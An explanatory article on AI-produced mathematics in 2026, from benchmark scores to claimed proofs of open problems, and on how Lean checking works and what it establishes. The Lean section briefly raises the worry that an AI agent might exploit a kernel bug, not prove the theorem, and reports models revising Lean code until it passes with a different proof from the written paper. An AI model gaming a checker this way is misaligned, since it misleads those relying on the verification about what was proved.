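Mathematicians mostly spend their time on smaller questions than the ones Bloom chose, such as a lemma they need for their next paper. First Proof uses questions of this kind from its organisers' unpublished work. The first ten, published in February 2026, all had short proofs that no model could have seen.

For the second round, in June, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the resulting 39 proofs, two or three to each proof, without knowing where each had come from. They judged novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. As at a journal, they could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, seven of the ten problems had at least one proof with a passing grade. The best system alone passed on six or seven problems, so the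 other three systems apparently added at most one.

Models succeeded on most of First Proof's questions but on 3% of Bloom's list, so either result alone could mislead a reader about how much of a mathematician's proving machines can do. Each First Proof question had a short proof that somebody had already found, whereas nobody who tried Bloom's problems had solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that the First Proof questions may be too easy for current systems, but those questions are closer to a mathematician's daily work and to what FrontierMath's makers hoped to imitate. First Proof is probably the better guide to whether a model can supply a missing lemma. It can't show whether the model would know which lemma was missing, because a mathematician has already supplied the statement.

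### How long after the exam score?

The first solutions at successive levels of importance came within about eight months. The table lists them with the best published Tier 4 score around that time.

| 2026 | First solution of its kind | Best Tier 4 score around then |
|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problem 728, solved more or less autonomously by GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March | Hypergraph problem that Epoch AI later judged too minor | 38% |
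| May | Unit distance conjecture, famous in its field | 48% |
| August | M₂₃ problem, a major advance, by people with AI | 88% (corrected exam) |
| September | Two of Bloom's 68 conjectures on a fixed budget | 97.6% (corrected exam) |

In January, March and September, the model that solved the open problem also had the high exam score, so there was no delay between the score and the solution. The first famous conjecture came two months after the hypergraph problem, and a major advance on Epoch AI's scale came three months after that, with human help.

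In May 2026 the best score passed 40%, a mark raised in the Effective Altruism Forum debate as a possible sign that AI would make genuine contributions to research within six or seven years. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Bloom counts among the results that marked a watershed, came out the same month. If anything, the score passed 40% too late to warn that such contributions were near.

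These dates don't show how good a typical attempt was, because the first success at any level is the best of an unknown number of tries. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 in January, Tao estimated that only 1–2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal human help. In September, Astra's success rate on a fixed budget was 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Tao's estimate covers all the open problems, including many that nobody had seriously tried, while Astra's rate is for the tenth of them that Bloom considered the most difficult and interesting.

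## Have AI systems produced mathematics that leading mathematicians could not?

OpenAI's first prominent claim of this kind was false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The researchers involved deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

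Finding papers that a specialist overlooked is useful, but people had already proved these theorems. The significance of each later claim therefore depends partly on how much of the answer was already published.

### An eighty-year-old conjecture about distances

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid with spacing 1 make 12 such pairs. A large grid does better if its spacing puts points one unit apart in many directions. With spacing 1/5, for example, points are one unit apart if they are separated by 5 steps across, or 3 across and 4 up, or 4 across and 3 up. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than such grids. Specifically, he conjectured that for any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough.

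In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that it fails for δ = 0.014, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. The gain is tiny for ordinary values of n, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹. But the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so even a δ this small refutes it.

OpenAI came across the disproof while evaluating the model. TensorFeed reports that the model was general-purpose, with no training on the problem and no special search tools, and that Sawin and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers checked the proof. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was impressed.

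Mathematicians have also used the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that followed from it. In one, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues refute the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which holds, roughly, that any finite set of numbers has either very many different pairwise sums or very many different pairwise products. Such follow-up work is a better sign of acceptance than praise, because it requires people to understand the argument.

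### Ten results from Astra

At the start of August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, a month before it released the model. One settled Erdős problem 183. Suppose a line in one of k colours joins each pair of points in a group. With two colours, six points are enough to guarantee a triangle whose sides all have the same colour, and with three colours it takes 17. Astra proved that the number of points needed to guarantee such a triangle grows faster than any exponential function of k.

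OpenAI chose which problems to pose and which results to publish. Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in tokens at its GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026), a blogger, took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

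The experts interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* disputed the originality of two results rather than their correctness. One result lowers the known upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-authored, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own.

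The other concerns groups, which are systems of operations that one can combine and undo. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a certain way, and Astra found one that they can't approximate. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned until he and some colleagues traced the key step to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

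OpenAI first announced that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade, but it later changed the wording.

### A result that nobody had asked for

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. The points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros are the negative even numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the others have real part 1/2. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of those others have real part 1/2.

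In August, an unreleased research version of Claude raised that proportion to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed each other's arguments. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The whole effort used 31 million output tokens.

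Claude's proof combines recent work by several number theorists with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. Another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to produce a Lean version. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

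Unlike Astra, Claude answered a different question from the one it had been given. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios in *AI is changing math* that the work showed AI could do "interesting mathematical research" rather than only solve the problems people give it. This is some evidence of research ability beyond problem solving, but it is modest because number theorists had been raising the same percentage for decades, so Claude didn't have to discover that it was worth raising.

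### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

Engineers and physicists use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with a quantity such as its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem statement accepts a proof of breakdown in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI announced such a proof on 8 September 2026.

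OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the problem. They reached the result in about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* [OpenAI publishes hundreds of mathematical results generated by an AI model]. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems, and that it began only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them.

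Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted closely related work. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had shown that certain other fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that they were extending a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean-checked proofs of three results but held back a fourth, on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker internal friction, because its check hadn't finished.

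Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times.

Mathematicians were close to a proof whether or not Buckmaster is right about his work. If he is right, some of the ideas in the AI's proof came from people who were about to publish. Martin Hairer said that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The episode therefore supports the claim that machines can work faster than mathematicians more than the claim that they can do what mathematicians can't.

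The mathematicians NPR spoke to believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The Clay Institute says that the problem has "apparently" been solved and that the proof needs analysis and checking.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

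On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model. It sorted them into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

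The manuscripts range over most of mathematics. They include a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions and a claimed resolution of the free group factor problem, a question in operator algebras open since the 1940s. Others contain claimed proofs of special cases of two Millennium problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. None solves a Millennium problem outright, according to Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*.

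The result that astonished number theorists also concerned the zeta function. It was about how far from the central line a zero can lie, whereas Claude's August result was about how many zeros lie on that line. Mathematicians had already ruled out zeros in a region near real part 1, but that region narrows toward zero width with height. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has real part above 7/8, which would rule out zeros in a strip of constant width.

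Such a strip tightens the bound on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x. If no zero has real part above θ, the error is at most about x^θ, ignoring factors that grow slowly. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The error in estimating that count is at most about 10²¹ if θ = 7/8, and at most about 10¹² under the full Riemann hypothesis.

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, wrote that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal". He had thought the model might enlarge the known region a little, and would have considered even that a massive breakthrough, according to The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*.

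However, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that this result and the Hodge result are exceptions to the procedure OpenAI followed for most of the release. People also edited the write-up of the zeta proof. The three-hour average therefore can't be taken as the time needed for the most impressive results. Sutherland advised treating any claim that one prompt to one agent solved a problem as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the work.

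OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to publish the papers, but the group did not endorse the results. By the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

### Why 372 out of 4,000 isn't a success rate

The 9% mentioned earlier is the 372 families divided by the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, but the true share of problems solved could be higher or lower.

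The model's true success rate could be higher than 372 in 4,000. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so a problem solved in an uninteresting way would count among the 4,000 problems posed but not among the 372 families of results. The rate could also be lower, because some families contain only progress on a problem and some of the proofs may be wrong. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. If each family has one main result, that makes about 156, or 4% of the problems posed.

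Even an exact percentage would mean little without a list of the failures. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 problems were open only because nobody had seriously tried them. A model that solved 90% of those and none of the others would solve 360 problems, or 9% of the total. A model that solved one problem in eleven at every level of difficulty would also solve about 9%. The two models would have very different mathematical abilities, but readers could distinguish them only by seeing the unsuccessful attempts, which OpenAI has not published.

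The same omission affects the average time per family. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the model used 12,000 hours to produce 372 families, or about 32 hours per family. That is still far less time than a mathematician would need, but about ten times the advertised average.

### Kakeya in every dimension

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The problem began as a question about how little area a needle can sweep out while turning to point in every direction. In the plane, a set can contain a needle of length 1 in every direction and still have zero area. The conjecture is that such a set must still have the same dimension as the space around it, under a definition of dimension that allows fractional values. Mathematicians had already proved this in two and three dimensions.

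OpenAI published the model's proof so that experts could start working through it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The general proof came within three weeks of the four-dimensional case, which appeared in the 6 October release. If the proof is correct, it settles a problem that specialists in geometry and analysis had worked on for decades, and one that is closer than most to the kind a leading mathematician would choose. It is still weaker evidence than the unit distance result, which outside experts have checked and used.

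### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. He used an internal version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

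Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about number systems simpler than the whole numbers. Stepanov proved a limit on the number of solutions of an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even when repeated zeros are counted several times, so the equation can't have too many solutions. Stepanov differentiated the polynomial to show that its zeros were repeated, but the whole numbers have no equivalent of differentiation.

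Alpöge says he found a substitute in a long chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote in his note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he hadn't mastered some of the mathematics it used. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) names higher-rank automorphic forms as one such area. So Alpöge chose the problem and the approach but relied on Claude for crucial steps that he couldn't yet explain.

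Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library quickly certified both the statement and the proof, on 21 November. Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that he ran the verification on his own computer and knew of at least three others.

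Alpöge also claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis about zeros to a wider class of functions. The verified proof covers the best-known family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not all the broader versions of the conjecture, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) [Riemann hypothesis proof certified by the Lean community].

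If the certificate is right, all the zeros in question lie on the line. The two earlier claims about the zeta function, that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line and that none has real part above 7/8, would then be true even if their own proofs are flawed. Claude's August bound and the result that Kontorovich thought worthy of a Fields Medal would both have been superseded within months by a stronger theorem that implies them.

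The Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but noted that the prize rules date from before AI. They require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He also pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof.

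### Had not, or could not?

Mathematicians may have been able to solve a problem even if none of them had. The physicist Edward Witten made this point about another of OpenAI's autumn results, a proof in mathematical physics that builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. He told Mint that he believes ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). Navier–Stokes and the group that Astra found also fit this pattern, since the main ideas were in print and someone had to put them together.

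Scientific American described Astra's trick as "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" and contrasted it with a profound intellectual leap. But people may not be capable of that much patience in practice. The library that Epoch AI supplied for its Erdős exam has 476,000 papers, which make about 113 billion pairs. Neither a person nor a model checks every pair, but a model trained on most of the literature can find a useful pair that no specialist would have had a reason to read together.

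The Riemann hypothesis is much harder to explain in this way. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that generations of leading mathematicians had tried to prove it, and that many others had stayed away because they saw no clear path. It is the best candidate for something that mathematicians couldn't do, at least within a practical length of time. But it doesn't show that Claude could have succeeded without Alpöge. In August, a version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when its only help was encouragement from a non-mathematician, though the version that Alpöge later worked with may have been a stronger model.

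Gowers gave perhaps the boldest assessment of the trend, saying that within a year AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher, according to Mediafax, which cites Sky News. The published results fit that description of AI's best proofs, but they fit it less well for a typical attempt, because a top researcher doesn't get to try 4,000 problems and publish the successes. Kontorovich's remark has the same limit, because he judged a theorem by what it would have meant as one person's achievement, and the model that produced it had far more attempts than any person has.

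The table sets out which sense of "superhuman" each result would support, assuming that it is correct.

| Result | What it would support | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős literature search, October 2025 | Faster than an expert at finding papers | No new mathematics |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Better than all the experts who had tried, on one problem | A single success |
| Astra's ten results, August | As good as experts, and much faster and cheaper | Some key ideas came from recent papers |
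| Claude's bound on zeta zeros, August | As good as experts, and much faster | It combined existing work |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Faster than experts who were already close | Dispute over unpublished human work |
| 372 families, October | Broader than any one expert, and much faster | Failures unpublished, many proofs not formalised |
| Kakeya, October | Better than all experts so far, on one problem | Experts had only begun to study it |
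| Riemann hypothesis, November | Better than all experts so far, on one problem | The work of a person and a model together |

None of these shows a system better than all mathematicians together across the whole subject. The October release comes closest to Jacob Hilton's "vastly superhuman" mathematics, because three hours is near his limit of a couple of hours. But his definition covers every problem a mathematician could have solved in about ten years. The model apparently left most of the 4,000 problems unsolved, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those a mathematician could have solved in ten years.

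### The missing exam scores

The most impressive mathematics of 2026 provides almost no direct evidence on whether exam scores predict research ability, because testing that requires both measurements for the same system. The model behind the October release is unnamed and has no published score on FrontierMath. The Claude that worked with Alpöge was an internal version, also with no known score, and an exam taken by the model alone couldn't measure what the two achieved together.

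Astra is a partial exception. An internal version produced the ten August results, and the model that OpenAI released a month later scored 97.6% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5, which scored 88%, is another. Alpöge had already used it to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a map made of polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. In August he gave Claude Astra's ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported that it solved five within a day.

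This suggests that two models with high exam scores can both settle significant open problems, but that their success depends heavily on which problems they are given. Fable 5 solved half of the problems on a list that OpenAI had compiled from Astra's successes, but none of the 68 that Bloom had compiled for their interest and difficulty. Being told which problems a machine can solve is a large hint, even without the solutions.

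A published score for the October model probably wouldn't help much. OpenAI says it turned to open problems because the model had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, so the model would presumably do about as well on Tier 4 as Astra did. A better model could solve only one more problem than Astra did, so the exam can't distinguish a system that solves 3% of Bloom's conjectures from one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

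## How are machine-made proofs checked, and what does a check establish?

A program can mark an exam answer immediately because the question's author has already found the correct value. An open problem has no answer key, so someone has to check any claimed solution, and checking can take longer than producing the solution.

Research also requires more reliability than an exam does. Suppose a long proof has 40 steps, each as hard as a Tier 4 problem, and a system gets each step right 97.6% of the time, Astra's score on that tier. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all 40 right only 38% of the time (0.976⁴⁰ ≈ 0.38). Unless a person or program caught the errors, most of its proofs of this length would contain a wrong step, which can invalidate the whole proof.

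### Referees and their limits

Mathematicians have traditionally relied on referees, experts who check a paper before a journal publishes it. Checking a long technical paper can take years, according to Information Age (2026). Sometimes the referees can't reach a verdict. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express reports that after years of review, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof. Hales then turned to formal proof, and formalising the argument took about 20 person-years.

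Other proofs have too few qualified readers. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* notes that some research areas have fewer than a dozen specialists. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked experts in formal proof to check one of his theorems because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. Half a year later they reported that his proof was correct.

People can now use language models to check proofs quickly and informally. On 20 November 2026, the day Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models, according to *A claimed proof of the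 Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

However, somebody has to check a model's objections too. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October results, and it called at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination". A reader who doesn't know the field can't tell whether that objection is correct.

### How Lean works

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for proving that software works as intended. Mathematicians adopted it and built a shared library called Mathlib, which held more than 270,000 theorems by June 2026, according to the developers of Lean (2026).

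In most programming languages, every piece of data has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer can check that a program returns data of its declared type. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and the data of that type are proofs of the statement. Proving the statement therefore means writing a program that returns data of that type. A false statement is a type with nothing in it, so no program can return data of that type.

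Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩, ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

- The first line defines "even". For a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), `IsEven n` is the proposition that some natural number k satisfies n = 2k.
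- The line that begins with `theorem` lists what the program takes in, which is two numbers m and n, a proof `hm` that m is even, and a proof `hn` that n is even.
- The next line gives the type of what the program must return, a proof that m + n is even.
- The line with `match` opens up the two proofs that came in.
- The last line names their contents and builds the new proof. The proof that m is even consists of a number a and a proof `ha` that m = 2a, and the other consists of b and a proof `hb` that n = 2b. The program returns the number a + b, together with a proof that m + n = 2(a + b). `omega` is a routine that finds simple arithmetic proofs like this one automatically.

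Nobody has to trust `omega`, or whoever wrote the rest of the program, because Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a small program that checks every step against the rules of logic. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs, which suits AI because the kernel checks a model's proof exactly as it checks a person's. If the last line returned a + b + 1 instead of a + b, `omega` would find no proof and Lean would reject the file.

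The kernel doesn't check whether the definitions mean what their names suggest. If somebody changed the first line to `∃ k : Nat, n = k`, every number would count as even, and Lean would still accept the theorem. Lean would also accept a "proof" under the original definition that 3 is even if somebody added the line `axiom trick : IsEven 3`, which assumes it. A reader can have Lean list the assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes the added axiom, but has to read the definition to notice that it was changed.

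The kernel can also have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that developers had found very few serious ones in earlier years, but that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and a short spike of discoveries followed. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked. The main defence is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

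Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning Lean processes all of it without errors? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### The Riemann hypothesis archive

Alpöge's proof is a good test of these questions because there was no written paper to check instead. His archive has 175,187 files and about 17.4 million lines of Lean. Within two days, several people had rerun it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

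| Check | Who made it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything compile? | Sutherland, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon, Michael Rubinstein of Waterloo and dozens of others | No errors in any of the 175,187 files |
| Does the proof rely on extra assumptions? | Sutherland | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Has anyone altered Mathlib's definitions? | Sutherland | All 8,322 compiled Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte |
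| Is the final theorem Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis? | The Lean and Mathlib communities, with two comparison programs | An exact match |
| Could a kernel bug explain the result? | Sutherland and the two communities, with several independent checkers | Every checker that finished accepted the proof |

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Alpöge's employer, Anthropic. That would be a reason for caution on its own, but the checkers are conventional programs, not language models, and other people got the same results. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* also reports that an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly.

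Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs at once. The one other possibility is that Mathlib's statement differs from Riemann's. In Mathlib's version, every complex number s at which the zeta function equals zero must have real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even number or s = 1. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must return something everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has a filler value there and the statement excludes that point.

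*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped the wording to suit Alpöge's argument. Experts in both Lean and number theory had also vetted the statement. Sutherland then tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) [Proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with Claude, verified in Lean]. A subtly wrong statement would probably fail this test.

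The wording matters more for the generalised hypothesis, because the verified code covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Someone who checked that the archive compiled and then relied on the name could apply the theorem to functions it doesn't cover.

### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came with a written paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper is correct, although many readers thought it did.

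They begin with a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked Astra to translate the argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, so the claim is true, but the written argument was still wrong.

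The same kind of mismatch appears in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point, the paper solves an equation in which a known function F determines an unknown one. The paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F to control the first m derivatives of the unknown function, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it adds up terms that shrink like a fourth power, while the paper adds up terms that shrink like a third. F has derivatives of every order, which is presumably why the weaker theorem was enough for the Lean proof. But a mathematician who used the paper's sharper estimate would be relying on a result that Lean has not checked.

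A second mismatch occurs in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean version also uses how steeply that difference varies, and it derives its bound differently.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because a model translating a proof into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts something. If a step in the paper is wrong or hard to formalise, the easiest way forward may be to prove the theorem differently, and nothing in the procedure penalises that. They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, because some ambiguities are harder to settle than whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit concerns the worst possible texts and doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular paper. When they asked Astra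 about the two passages in the Navier–Stokes paper, it reported each mismatch in under four minutes.

They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem but the paper contains something different. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof has passed a very strict check, but the written proof, which is the one people can read, still needs a referee.

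### Sign errors and missing formal proofs

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 of the 719 main results in its October release, or about 42%. This counts manuscripts rather than families of results, so the share of families with a checked main result may differ. According to Torres, nobody had put many of the October proofs through Buzzard's tests by mid-November.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A faithful Lean version of the argument would have failed to compile at that step.

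These three manuscripts and the fourteen that OpenAI revised bring the total with acknowledged faults after one day to 17 out of 722, or 2.4%. The true share is probably higher, because hardly anyone could have read a long manuscript closely by then. The three also show how one error can spread when a system writes papers that build on each other. A referee who accepted the first would have had a reason to accept the other two.

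OpenAI took the opposite approach to its proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. In late October it was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. This avoids a public withdrawal if the proof is wrong, but until it is released, nobody else can look for errors the committee might miss.

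### New results and understood ones

A formal proof can be valid without proving anything new. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. The code followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof. This was a remarkable feat of translation, since a one-page textbook proof can take a person days or weeks to formalise, according to Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn. But the kernel would have checked a proof of a new theorem in the same way, because it has no record of what people have already proved. OpenAI's ten August results also all had Lean proofs, which couldn't settle whether two of the key arguments came from earlier papers.

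People may also not understand a proof that a computer has accepted, and nobody yet fully understands Alpöge's. He said written versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 20 pages every working day would take about 50 years. According to unwire.hk, Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the proof's methods to help colleagues get started.

### How much checking did the October release need?

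Suppose each of the 719 manuscripts needs two referees for 40 hours each. Suppose also that where a formal proof exists, one expert can compare the formal statement with the claimed theorem in four hours, and that a working year is 2,000 hours. The table shows what follows from these guesses.

| What people do | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Referee all 719 manuscripts | 57,520 | 29 |
| Referee the 419 without a formal main result, and check only the statements of the other 300 | 34,720 | 17 |
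| Check only the statements, if all 719 had formal proofs | 2,876 | 1.4 |

If each referee needed 150 hours instead of 40, which is plausible for a long paper in an unfamiliar style, the figure in the first row would rise to 108 years. Overlap between manuscripts in the same family would lower it.

Few mathematicians referee full time. If each gave 100 hours a year, the work in the first row would take 575 of them a year. As a rough comparison, the First Proof project used 30 referees for 39 short proofs, and at that ratio the October release would need about 550. The work also can't be spread evenly, because only specialists can referee most of these papers. A field with ten specialists might receive twenty papers at once.

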